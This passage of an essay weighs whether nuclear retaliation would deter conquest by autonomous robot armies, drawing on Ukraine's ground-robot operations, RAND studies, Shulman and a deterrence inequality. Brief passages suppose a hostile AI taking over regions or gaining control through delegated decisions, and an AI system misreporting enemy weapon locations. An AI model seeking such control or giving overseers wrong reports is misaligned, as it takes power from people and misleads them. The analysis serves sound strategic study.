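# Would nuclear deterrence prevent conquest by autonomous military forces?

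## Nuclear deterrence and autonomous military forces

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a nuclear response that would harm the attacker more than the action would benefit it. Governments have relied on it since the early Cold War, mainly to prevent nuclear attacks and large invasions. An autonomous system is a weapon, vehicle or robot that carries out its task, including choosing actions or targets, without continuous human direction. No state yet has an army of such machines. Ukraine and Russia both send thousands of ground robots to the front, but people control most of them.

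If a country far ahead in artificial intelligence built an autonomous army, it could attempt AI-enabled conquest, which means taking and keeping territory by force, mainly with autonomous systems, and possibly expelling or killing the people who live there. Whether the victim's nuclear weapons would deter it depends on how nuclear threats work and on what machines can do on land.

### How a nuclear threat works

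A defender can deter an attack by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment is the threat to inflict pain after an attack. If Russia fired missiles at American cities, the United States would fire back at Russian ones, and Russian leaders know it. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, as when a country packs its border with so many mines, guns and drones that an invading army expects to stall there. Nuclear weapons deter mostly by punishment. A missile on a submarine does nothing to stop tanks or robots at the border, but it can deter an invasion because the retaliation would outweigh anything the invader could gain.

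A country can punish an attacker only if it can still retaliate after the attack. The ability to do so with nuclear weapons is called second-strike capability. For example, a British missile submarine hidden in the Atlantic could still fire after an attacker had destroyed every military base in Britain. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called this capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence on the 80,000 Hours podcast. When two rivals both have it, a first strike by either would lead to its own destruction. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, and it has existed between the United States and Russia for decades.

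Deterrence also depends on credibility, meaning how far the attacker believes that the defender would carry out its threat. Few people doubt that France would retaliate for a nuclear strike on Paris, but nobody would believe a French threat to start a nuclear war over a fishing boat. The credibility of a threat to use nuclear weapons over the loss of a province to an army of robots falls somewhere between those two.

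Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, gave the standard argument on the same podcast for why nuclear weapons would help even a country that is hopelessly behind in technology. Once both sides have them, contests depend less on who has the stronger economy or army and more on who cares more about the outcome and will take the greater risk. He gave the example of the United States, which has an economy about fifteen times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces, yet faces firm limits on what it can force Russia to do. Those limits are tightest where a state's core interests are at stake, such as its territory or the survival of its government.

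Nuclear weapons do not prevent all fighting. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes a recent case in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of its yearbook. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, and both governments took steps to keep the conflict from growing.

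### Who has nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired weapons that Russia, the United States and France have yet to dismantle.

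| State | Military stockpile | Total including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

Some of these numbers are rough because Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and analysts estimate North Korea's arsenal partly from how much plutonium and enriched uranium it could have produced. SIPRI gives the same world totals and estimates that 4,012 warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on high alert, nearly all Russian or American.

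States can launch nuclear weapons from silos, mobile launchers, submarines and aircraft. A silo is a hardened underground shaft with a missile inside. A mobile launcher is a very large truck that carries a missile and can hide under a bridge or in a tunnel. Missile submarines can stay submerged for months. According to Winter-Levy, the largest can carry as many as 200 warheads. Bombers are easier to see but can take off at short notice, and a government can call them back.

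The mix varies by country. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers but no mobile launchers. Winter-Levy said this is because Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their highways. Russia has all four. China has mobile launchers and submarines, and has been filling three large new silo fields. France uses submarines and aircraft. Britain uses only submarines, although it plans to buy twelve F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026).

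Nuclear-armed states also differ in readiness. China, India and Pakistan store all or nearly all of their warheads away from the missiles that would carry them. A nuclear-armed state may therefore have more than 1,600 warheads on missiles and at bomber bases, or a few dozen in a depot. How many would survive a surprise attack by an AI-equipped opponent is a separate question.

### Remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy

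News reports use "robot" for machines with very different amounts of human direction. A person steers a remote-controlled machine and fires its weapon from a distance. A partially autonomous machine does part of the job without help, such as steering the last few hundred metres to a target a person has picked. A fully autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets itself.

Most ground robots in Ukraine are remote-controlled. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, explains that this is a weakness because the operator needs an unbroken link to the machine. The enemy can jam a radio link, and hills or bad weather can interrupt it. Nobody can jam a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits the robot's range, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. Giving a robot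 enough onboard computing power to drive itself across a battlefield makes it much more expensive. Ukrainian units cope by fitting several control systems to each robot, so a backup takes over when one fails.

Partial autonomy has gone furthest in the air. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports findings from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank whose researchers interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small explosive drones that a pilot flies through a video feed, hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time, or 70 to 80 percent when software takes over the final approach. With that software, a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and the guidance module costs $50 to $100. Other software recognises vehicles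 and infantry at about a kilometre. The researchers found no system in Ukraine that ran the whole sequence from search to strike without a human.

24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, a Russian-language report from a Ukrainian broadcaster, makes a more ambitious claim, that heavy drones drop ground robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and the robots then make their own way to assigned targets. If this is accurate, the navigation is impressive, but people still chose the targets. Getting from a working prototype to a whole army is also slow. In a Carnegie Endowment assessment (2026), a former US Army aviation officer expects AI to spread more easily through intelligence analysis and decision support than through physical autonomous systems.

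The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence of what machines can physically do under fire, but much weaker evidence of what an army directed by software could do.

### What machines have done on the ground in Ukraine

To conquer territory, an army has to strike, which means destroying people and equipment at a distance. It also has to seize ground by driving off the defenders, and hold it against counterattack. If people live there, it then has to govern, expel or kill them.

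Machines can clearly carry out strikes. Unmanned systems cause about 80 percent of Russian casualties, according to Verkkouutiset's *Robotit eivät vuoda verta*, a Finnish report based on Politico's coverage.

News coverage has focused on seizing ground. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots instead of infantry, and operators steered the robots by hand. The best-known case came in the summer of 2025, when the NC13 unit of Ukraine's Third Separate Assault Brigade sent ground robots and drones against a Russian position. Two Russian soldiers came out with their hands up and followed directions. A pilot controlled the machines from miles behind the front. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told CNN that nobody had fired a shot (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026, *‘Robots don’t bleed’*). The unit claims this was a historic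 first, but the reporters noted that the claim is hard to corroborate.

On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a position using only unmanned systems for the first time in the war. This is very likely the same case, because Zinkevych has since dated the operation that Zelensky announced to the summer of 2025. Zelensky gave no location, date or scale, and the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak told The Moscow Times (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026) that it was probably a small, secondary position. There have been other unmanned assaults, including a small one in May 2026 in which the 100th Mechanised Brigade used three robots. One distracted the defenders while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter.

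The largest test so far was Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive by Ukraine's Third Army Corps near the town of Lyman between March and October 2026. Remote-controlled vehicles cleared mines, fired grenade launchers at bunkers and then blew themselves up inside the bunkers. According to Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*, the vehicles cleared 30 kilometres of routes in the Shandryholove sector. They cleared one especially difficult section in two nights, which would have taken two companies of engineers a week. Heavy drones also lifted armed robots over the front line, which Axe (2026) describes in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* as apparently the first all-robot air assault.

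But infantry still had to ride in and hold the ground after the robots had dealt with mines and bunkers, as the military reporter David Axe stresses in *Armored assaults aren't dead* (2026). The corps says it regained 277 square kilometres, while Axe puts the gain at around 34 square miles, or about 88 square kilometres. Commanders admitted that the operation would be hard to repeat because it took so much technical coordination, according to an account relayed in UA.News' *Ukrainian military reports regaining 277 km² during Vivaldi*. Christopher Tuck of King's College London called the operation a limited success.

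There is one reported attack by a large number of ground robots without infantry, also near Lyman, at the end of October 2026. It is the largest known all-robot ground attack, and it appears to have captured nothing. According to Russian sources cited in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026), eighteen of the robots carried pairs of anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were packed with explosives. The Russians say they spotted the machines early and destroyed them with drones. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the action by 6 November. In *Роботи замість піхоти*, Axe accepts that the attack took place and apparently failed, but points out that some of these robots cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars, so Ukraine can afford to try again, which seems fair.

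It is harder to judge whether robots can hold territory. The Third Army Corps says that one robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with light maintenance and a recharge every two days. Perhaps more telling, few people now defend much of the line. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors at most twelve fighters hold between five and ten kilometres of front, with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery doing the work that infantry used to do. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, nevertheless expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry beside them.

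Both can be right, because "holding" territory can mean keeping an enemy out or occupying it. Ukraine's defence ministry wants a "kill zone" 15 to 20 kilometres deep along the front, where drones and robots operate non-stop. Machines can keep an enemy out of a strip like that, but nobody on either side can live in it, so this doesn't show that machines can occupy a town.

Machines did not govern people in any of these cases. The closest example is the pair of Russian soldiers who followed a robot's directions, but those directions came from a pilot. An occupier has to tell residents from fighters, search houses, settle disputes and keep the water running among people, most of whom want it gone. Zinkevych, whose unit probably has as much experience with combat robots as any, doubts that AI can reliably tell friend from foe and wants a human to make the final decision. The inability of today's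 machines to govern a population is a practical obstacle to occupation, but much less of an obstacle for an attacker who means to expel or kill the inhabitants, because that attacker could skip most of this work.

Most robots at the front carry ammunition and food forward and bring the wounded back. Ukraine's defence ministry had recorded nearly 168,000 supply and evacuation missions by 19 October 2026. In August alone, Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 25,000 missions of all kinds, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Russia's losses are also heavy. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, although Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally since 2022 is only 3,213. On either count, an army that fights this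 way needs factories that can replace machines by the thousand.

### Mass against quality

That makes numbers important. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., January 2026), a RAND study, divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. In its best-known part, the study concludes that AI favours quantity over quality.

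The reasoning rests on a formula from the First World War, the Lanchester square law. It applies when every machine on one side can shoot at every machine on the other. A larger force then has a double advantage, since it deals more damage and also has more machines to absorb the damage it takes. Fighting strength therefore grows with the square of numbers:

strength = quality × (number of machines)²

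ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the study's example, in which one air force has 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 1 × 950², or 902,500. The drones win, and by the same formula about 300 of them survive. In general, a ninefold edge in quality is worth only a threefold edge in numbers. The RAND team takes nine to one as roughly the most any side could hope for against a sophisticated opponent, because Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, outclassed the American P-51 Mustang by about that margin in 1945.

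On this account, AI makes it cheaper to field a large force. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or years of flight training, and an air force can store it like a missile. The researchers estimate that the price of one crewed Chinese J-20 would buy 4.7 robotic fighters similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. Under the square law, that numerical advantage would cancel out a quality advantage of about 22 to one. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, similarly argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of drones cheap enough to lose could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces.

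The square law is a crude model that leaves out range, bases, weather and supply. Its central assumption often fails on land, where hills and buildings keep most machines out of each other's sight. It also favors neither attacker nor defender, and a country that fears invasion can buy cheap drones too, as Ukraine has done. If the RAND team is right, though, the size of an army would depend much less on how many young people a country can recruit and much more on what its factories can produce. A rich state with few soldiers to spare could then consider wars that it would now avoid.

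The study's other findings suggest that better AI alone would not bring easy victory. The authors expect AI to help forces hide at least as much as it helps their enemies find them, by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. They add that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no method is guaranteed to give an exact answer quickly, however powerful the computer. This limit applies to the worst cases, and in practice a finder can often manage with a good guess. The authors expect armies to keep today's compromise, in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them, because front-line units will still know things that headquarters does not. They think AI could eventually favour the defender in cyber conflict by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws, although the AI systems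 would themselves become targets. In all these areas, they expect the advantage to go to the military that reorganises itself best, which need not be the one with the best algorithms.

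## The argument that retaliation would deter conquest by machines

### Why an attacker might want land without its people

A state that could build an army in its factories would still need a reason to use it. Conquerors have usually wanted people as well as land, because they needed someone to dig coal, run machines and pay taxes. Automation could remove that need, and with it one of the few practical reasons for a conqueror not to kill or expel the inhabitants.

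The independent researcher Carl Shulman described an economy of this kind in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Today, a country that keeps adding factories runs short of workers, so each new factory adds less than the last. If AI systems did the thinking and robots did the physical work, machines could keep building more machines as long as they had energy and materials. Shulman thinks the stock of equipment could then double in well under a year. Growth would slow only when the owners ran out of metals or places to put solar panels, or when the waste heat became too much for the planet.

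Those limits are a long way off. Humanity uses about 10 trillion watts, while sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere carries about 200,000 trillion. Shulman estimates that capturing 5 to 10 percent of it would provide a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 artificial minds as energy-efficient as a human brain. Economic and military power would then depend mainly on access to natural resources and much less on the number and skill of a country's people, so an empty, sunny desert could be worth more than a crowded industrial city.

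Shulman also warns about dictators who no longer need their own citizens. A dictator today needs people to serve in the army and the police, to work and to pay taxes, so even a cruel one has some reason to treat them tolerably. Robots could do all of that. The citizens' safety would then depend on the ruler's intentions and on foreign pressure. A conqueror would have even less reason to spare foreigners, who owe the new ruler nothing and may fight back.

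Scholars were debating whether conquest pays long before anyone proposed robot armies, and they argued mostly about how people respond to occupation. The usual view was that modern nationalism had made conquest unprofitable, because an occupier would spend more on suppressing strikes, sabotage and uprisings than it could take. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied occupations of industrial societies, from Belgium in the First World War to Eastern Europe under Soviet control. He rejected the usual view, concluding that ruthless invaders could repress opposition and force the defeated to collaborate.

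Brooks (1999) reports in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* that Liberman even expected modern technology to help occupiers. Cameras and databases make it easier to watch people, and workers who no longer grow their own food must work for the occupier or starve. Brooks disagreed, arguing that much of the wealth in the most advanced economies lies in the knowledge of skilled people, the best of whom can often leave. Captured machines are less useful without the staff who know how to run them. Investors will not risk money on new ideas under a ruler who may confiscate the profits, and it is much harder to check whether an engineer is thinking hard than whether a labourer is digging. Factories also depend on parts from abroad, so an invader might capture a gearbox plant but have no engines to go with the gearboxes.

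Brooks also suspects that Liberman's cases were too easy. Liberman included only invaders that had already won and begun taking resources, and a country that collapses quickly, as France did in 1940, may also be easy to exploit. The only case from after the Second World War, Soviet control of Eastern Europe, looks like a loss for the occupier. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier by putting subsidies to Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year.

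Automation would disrupt the arguments on both sides of this debate. Nearly every cost that Brooks lists comes from needing the conquered people to work, invent or cooperate. An attacker that wanted sunlight and copper, and brought its own machines to collect them, would not need the inhabitants for anything, and they would take up land, use energy and perhaps resist. Liberman thought an occupier had to be ruthless to run a captured industrial region, and this attacker's ruthlessness could extend to killing or expelling the inhabitants. Neither Liberman nor Brooks considers this possibility, but it follows fairly directly from applying Brooks's reasons to the economy Shulman describes.

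A rich automated state might also see little reason to conquer others. Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, argues that developed countries generally prefer buying resources to stealing them. As countries grow richer, they make less use of land, minerals and unskilled labour, and occupying a foreign population takes many expensive soldiers. In three conflict datasets, Gartzke finds that battle deaths fall as countries develop, both for the developed states and for their opponents, and attributes this to a shift away from fighting over territory. Automation would weaken part of this explanation, because minerals and land would matter more again and robots would make occupation less labour-intensive. But states could still buy access to resources, and Shulman expects some governments, such as the United Arab Emirates, to invite this kind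 of construction because of the enormous income it would bring.

An ambitious state could also expand where nobody lives. Most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and space has vastly more energy that no state owns. A robotic industry that doubled twelve times in a year would be 4,096 times its original size, so a country with a year's lead could, in Shulman's view, outgrow its rivals without invading anyone. If it did want inhabited land, it might prefer driving people out to killing them. Shulman points out that even a very nasty regime could let people emigrate without giving up much. An attacker could therefore plausibly want land without its people, but it would have to want that land more than the alternatives.

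### The case for deterrence

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make the argument most clearly in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is extremely capable of solving complex problems and achieving goals in the real world. They accept that if only one country had AGI, it might well defeat every other country in a conventional war. It could design new missiles, attack its enemies' computer networks with the equivalent of 100 million brilliant codebreakers, and send out millions of drones that each flew as well as the best fighter ace of the Second World War.

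But some of those other countries could destroy it in return. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if AGI leaves second-strike capability intact, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world". If AGI allowed one state to disable everyone else's nuclear weapons, that state could demand tribute or annex large parts of the globe. They do not claim to know which will happen, but they think it far from obvious that AI could disarm a major nuclear power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees and expects superintelligent AI to find and disable the weapons.

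Goldstein and Salib think the United States could probably still make a credible threat to retaliate for an invasion of its own territory, but they doubt it could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States and nobody would have believed that Washington would risk its own cities over it. A United States that lost the AI race would therefore lose much of its power to police the world, including the ability to win proxy wars, but could still defend its own land.

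This distinction matters because people often discuss "AI dominance" as if it were one thing. A state could dominate trade, space and every regional war and still be unable to take any Russian territory. The argument also does not apply to Estonia or Taiwan, which have no nuclear weapons of their own.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion from the idea that the more determined side tends to prevail in nuclear contests. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy called this the "balance of nerves" and credited it to the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. The weaker side can take steps that make a nuclear war or accident somewhat more likely, without having to promise certain destruction, and the stronger side has to decide how much of that risk to accept. If the weaker side is defending its own territory, its opponent has good reason to stop first.

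North Korea is their most striking example. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times as large, yet they have had little success in making North Korea do anything it strongly wants to avoid. If a thousandfold economic advantage helps so little, a further advantage from AI might not help much either. The example doesn't fully isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because North Korea also has artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China, and either might have protected it without them.

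A larger difficulty is that conquest, unlike coercion, does not require the defending government to give in. A stubborn government can refuse an attacker's demands, but a robot army that has occupied a valley does not need anyone's agreement. The defender must then choose between accepting the loss and starting a nuclear exchange, which tests its resolve as well as the attacker's. Winter-Levy also mentions Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite enormous technological superiority, but in both wars it was trying to shape how people were governed, not to empty the land.

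One commenter on an internet forum writes that individuals are unlikely to rebel against a hostile AI, but that large nuclear countries might fight it if they saw it taking over other countries or regions. One reply to this argument is that a state with self-replicating factories could build so many interceptors and bunkers that a thousand incoming missiles would do it little harm. Another is that an AI would not need to invade, because companies and governments would hand it more and more decisions as long as its decisions made them richer. In that case, there would be no attack to retaliate against. That may be the more serious worry for the world in general, but it is a different danger from military conquest.

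### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. **Survival.** Enough of the defender's nuclear forces, and of the means to command them, would survive whatever the attacker did first.
2. **Identification.** The defender could establish who had carried out or ordered the attack.
3. **Decision.** Someone with the authority to order retaliation would do so over the loss in question.
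4. **Value.** Retaliation would destroy things that the attacker values more than it values what it would gain.

If all four are true and the attacker believes them, a rational attacker stays at home.

Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons deals with whether the weapons would survive an attack. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undo mutual assured destruction. Others, including Edward Geist, expect AI to make weapons easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's view.

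The remaining premises get less attention, partly because they seemed safe during the Cold War. It would have been obvious who had sent ten Soviet divisions into West Germany, and Soviet leaders plainly valued Moscow. It would be less obvious who had sent unmarked machines. A president may also hesitate to kill millions of people over an attack in which few had yet died, and a ruler with a deep bunker and an automated economy might care less about losing cities than earlier rulers did. A government worried about the decision to retaliate could try to remove humans from it, for example with a "dead hand" system that launches automatically, though Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous.

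### The deterrence condition

Since retaliation is never certain, an attacker has to weigh the harm it would do by its likelihood. The four premises then fit into a single inequality, the deterrence condition. An attack is deterred when

s × a × w × L > G

The first three terms are probabilities, and all five are the attacker's own estimates. L and G must be in the same unit. The table defines each term and gives two examples with invented numbers.

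| Term | Meaning | Large invasion | Small seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that enough nuclear forces survive to retaliate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a | Chance that the defender identifies the attacker, if forces survive | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| w | Chance that someone with authority orders retaliation, if forces survive and the defender knows whom to hit | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| L | What the attacker would lose in the retaliation | 100 | 100 |
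| s × a × w × L | Expected loss | 72.9 | 1.62 |
| G | What the attacker would gain from the attack, compared with not attacking | 5 | 5 |
| Result | | Deterred | Not deterred |

In the large invasion, each of the three steps has a 90 percent chance of going as the defender hopes, so the chance that all three do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent. The attacker would then lose 100, which makes its expected loss 72.9. This is far more than the gain of 5, so the attacker does better by leaving the defender alone.

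That result leaves a lot of room for error. When the loss is twenty times the gain, the attack stops being worthwhile once the overall chance of retaliation passes 5 percent. The condition would still just hold if all three probabilities fell to 0.37. Retaliation therefore doesn't have to be certain, or even likely, to deter an invasion. This is the argument's main strength, and critics who show only that retaliation is doubtful have not answered it.

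Because the probabilities are multiplied, however, deterrence can fail when only one of them is very low. If two are 90 percent, deterrence fails once the third drops below about 6 percent. The defender's anger would not deter an attacker who could reliably destroy its missiles, nor would any number of surviving missiles deter an attacker who could stay anonymous.

The small seizure shows how this could happen without any technical breakthrough. Suppose the attacker sends robots to take a strip of thinly populated borderland and then stops, hoping that the defender will accept the loss rather than escalate. Strategists call this a fait accompli. The defender's missiles are all intact and everyone knows who attacked, but the attacker puts the chance of a nuclear response at only 2 percent. This lowers the attacker's expected loss to 1.62, so the attack goes ahead.

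That example understates deterrence a little because it keeps the gain at 5, and a strip of borderland is normally worth less than a whole country. If the strip were worth only 1, an expected loss of 1.62 would again be enough to deter the attack. Small seizures are dangerous only where the chance of retaliation falls faster than the value of the land, as it might if the strip held a rich lithium deposit and very few people.

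### Where the formula is too simple

The formula helps show which premise matters under which conditions, but nobody can measure its terms, and it leaves out several things that could change the answer.

The three probabilities depend on each other, so multiplying them is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have gone well, as the definitions in the table do. Multiplying separate estimates can give a badly wrong result. If each chance is 0.9 on its own, the chance that all three hold must lie between 0.7 and 0.9 however they are connected, which is enough to deter the invasion. If each is 0.4, multiplying gives 0.064, which would be just enough to deter it, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 0.4, so the invasion might not be deterred.

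Such connections are likely, because the attacker chooses the kind of attack. Bombing the defender's missile bases makes it less likely that any missiles survive, but much more likely that the defender will fire those that do. Quietly occupying a valley leaves every missile working but gives the defender little reason to launch one. A defender is safe only if the condition holds for every attack the enemy could choose, so it would learn very little from an average across attacks.

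Deterrence can also fail through misperception. Suppose an AI system reports that it has found almost all of the defender's weapons, and the attacker's leaders lower their estimate of s to 0.02. With the other numbers as in the large invasion, the expected loss is again 1.62, and they attack. If the system was wrong and s was really 0.9, the retaliation comes anyway, and deterrence has failed even though the defender's arsenal was intact when the leaders chose to attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust a machine that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, especially as nobody can rehearse the strike. Such doubts protect the defender, but less so if leaders have spent years watching the same system be right about everything else.

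Deterrence may also be stronger than the formula implies, at least against cautious leaders. The formula treats a 1.62 percent chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1.62, but a head of government might well refuse to accept a one-in-sixty chance of nuclear war over some borderland. Winter-Levy observes that states know what nuclear war looks like, whereas the rewards of winning an AI race are much harder to picture.

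The chance of retaliation can also change during a crisis. In the formula, the defender makes a single decision after the attack, whereas Winter-Levy describes a contest in which each side can raise the risk step by step. After losing the strip of borderland, the defender could put its missiles on alert and move troops towards the robots. An attacker who first estimated the chance of retaliation at 2 percent might soon raise that estimate to 10 percent, which would make the expected loss 8.1. The attacker might then withdraw, but the defender's moves also make an accidental war more likely.

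The gain G is perhaps the most uncertain quantity, because it depends on what the attacker would have if it kept the peace. A rich country at peace can trade, buy minerals and build in places that nobody owns. If the land is worth 5 but the attacker would lose trade worth 4 by going to war, then G is only 1, and even the weak threat in the case of the small seizure is enough to deter it. Gartzke's finding that developed countries fight less over territory suggests that rich states have normally had little to gain from conquest, and nuclear weapons may get some of the credit for a peace that those states wanted anyway.

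Fear, however, makes deterrence harder. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with AGI might attack to win before its rivals have it too. If its leaders believed that a rival would otherwise overtake and destroy them within a few years, peace would be worth very little to them and G could rise above 72.9. Even likely and devastating retaliation would then fail to deter them, because they would expect to lose nearly as much by waiting.

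## Which seizures of territory would bring a nuclear response

In the two invented examples, the attacker put the chance of retaliation at 90 percent for a large invasion and 2 percent for the seizure of some borderland. The nuclear threshold, the level of loss or threat at which a state would use nuclear weapons, lies somewhere between those losses. No government has published a precise threshold, and its leaders may not know exactly where it is. But most nuclear-armed states have described in general terms when they would use their weapons, and several have lost land or suffered attacks on their bases without using them.

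### Land grabs since 1918

The attacker in the borderland example attempted a fait accompli. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman compares this to a theft. An armed robber who wants a man's wallet could shoot him and take it, or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over. The robber could also grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack to get it back. The victim of a land grab likewise has to start a fight to get the land back, and may decide that the land isn't worth it.

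Altman has collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of his book about them, large conquests have become much rarer since the Second World War, but small seizures have continued. Attackers now more often take a small area and then try to avoid a war, whereas before 1945 they often started a war and then occupied a large area. The National Interest reports from Altman's earlier data that threats alone had won territory only twice since 1945, compared with 82 land grabs.

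Altman found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that attackers increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison, because the victim is less likely to go to war over them. The borderland with the lithium deposit fits this description. However, Altman and Lee argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (2022) that the material value of land explains few of these seizures. States more often take land to be seen taking it, in many cases because officers want to advance their careers. A state that wanted a desert for its solar panels would have a different motive from most attackers in the data, and might not be satisfied with a small piece.

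Altman also counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one led to war, when Argentina took the Falkland Islands in 1982 from Britain, which had nuclear weapons. Britain sent a fleet that recaptured the islands in about ten weeks. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, writes that Argentina's leaders had not expected the British navy to come. The case shows that a nuclear arsenal doesn't always prevent a small seizure. Altman's list includes only the seizures that states attempted, so it can't be used to estimate how often an arsenal does prevent one.

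Some nuclear-armed governments seem to understand this. Russia, for example, stations troops on the Kuril Islands, which Japan claims, instead of relying on its warheads alone to protect them. Kofman considers such garrisons a sensible precaution, since an attacker who has to fight soldiers can't expect to take the land without a war.

An attacker can also take one small piece of territory after another, which strategists call salami slicing. Suppose an attacker values a province at 30 and the harm from nuclear retaliation at 100. If taking the whole province at once carries a 50 percent chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 50, so the attacker leaves it alone. If the attacker takes the province in ten pieces, each with a 1 percent chance of retaliation, the chance of at least one nuclear response is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. The expected loss is then less than 10, and the attacker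 gets the whole province.

The defender can counter this by reacting more strongly each time. If the chance of retaliation rises by one percentage point with every piece, the fourth piece is worth 3 to the attacker but adds an expected loss of 4, so the attacker has no reason to take it. However, it is hard to convince the attacker that the defender will respond differently to the fourth piece than to the first three.

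### Small wars between nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons may even make small attacks safer for the attacker. Under mutual assured destruction, one rival may feel free to start a limited conventional war, expecting the other won't dare to escalate. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. They now associate it with Glenn Snyder, who set out the logic in 1965, but Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, finds a clear statement of the idea by the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart in 1956. During the Cold War, the paradox made American strategists worry that the Soviet Union would feel confident enough to invade Western Europe. Many wanted to make such an invasion more likely to lead to nuclear war, which they called "coupling", a euphemism for destabilising the nuclear balance.

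*Threading the Needle* (2025) examines when limited force works in crises between nuclear powers. The attacker needs a way of winning that avoids the steps most likely to cause escalation, such as sinking the victim's missile submarines or advancing deep into its territory. It also needs second-strike capability, so that the victim would face nuclear retaliation if it responded to a local defeat with nuclear weapons. The study identifies thirteen demands that one nuclear-armed state made of another while threatening a limited conventional victory. Five worked, and in all five the state making the demand met both conditions.

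Thirteen cases is a small sample, and whether a state had a workable limited option is partly a matter of judgement. But a country with a secure nuclear arsenal and a large lead in autonomous forces would probably meet both conditions more often than any country in the sample, because it could strike more precisely, finish sooner and stop at a line it chose. A weaker nuclear power should therefore not expect its missiles alone to protect every kilometre of its border.

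### Threats that leave something to chance

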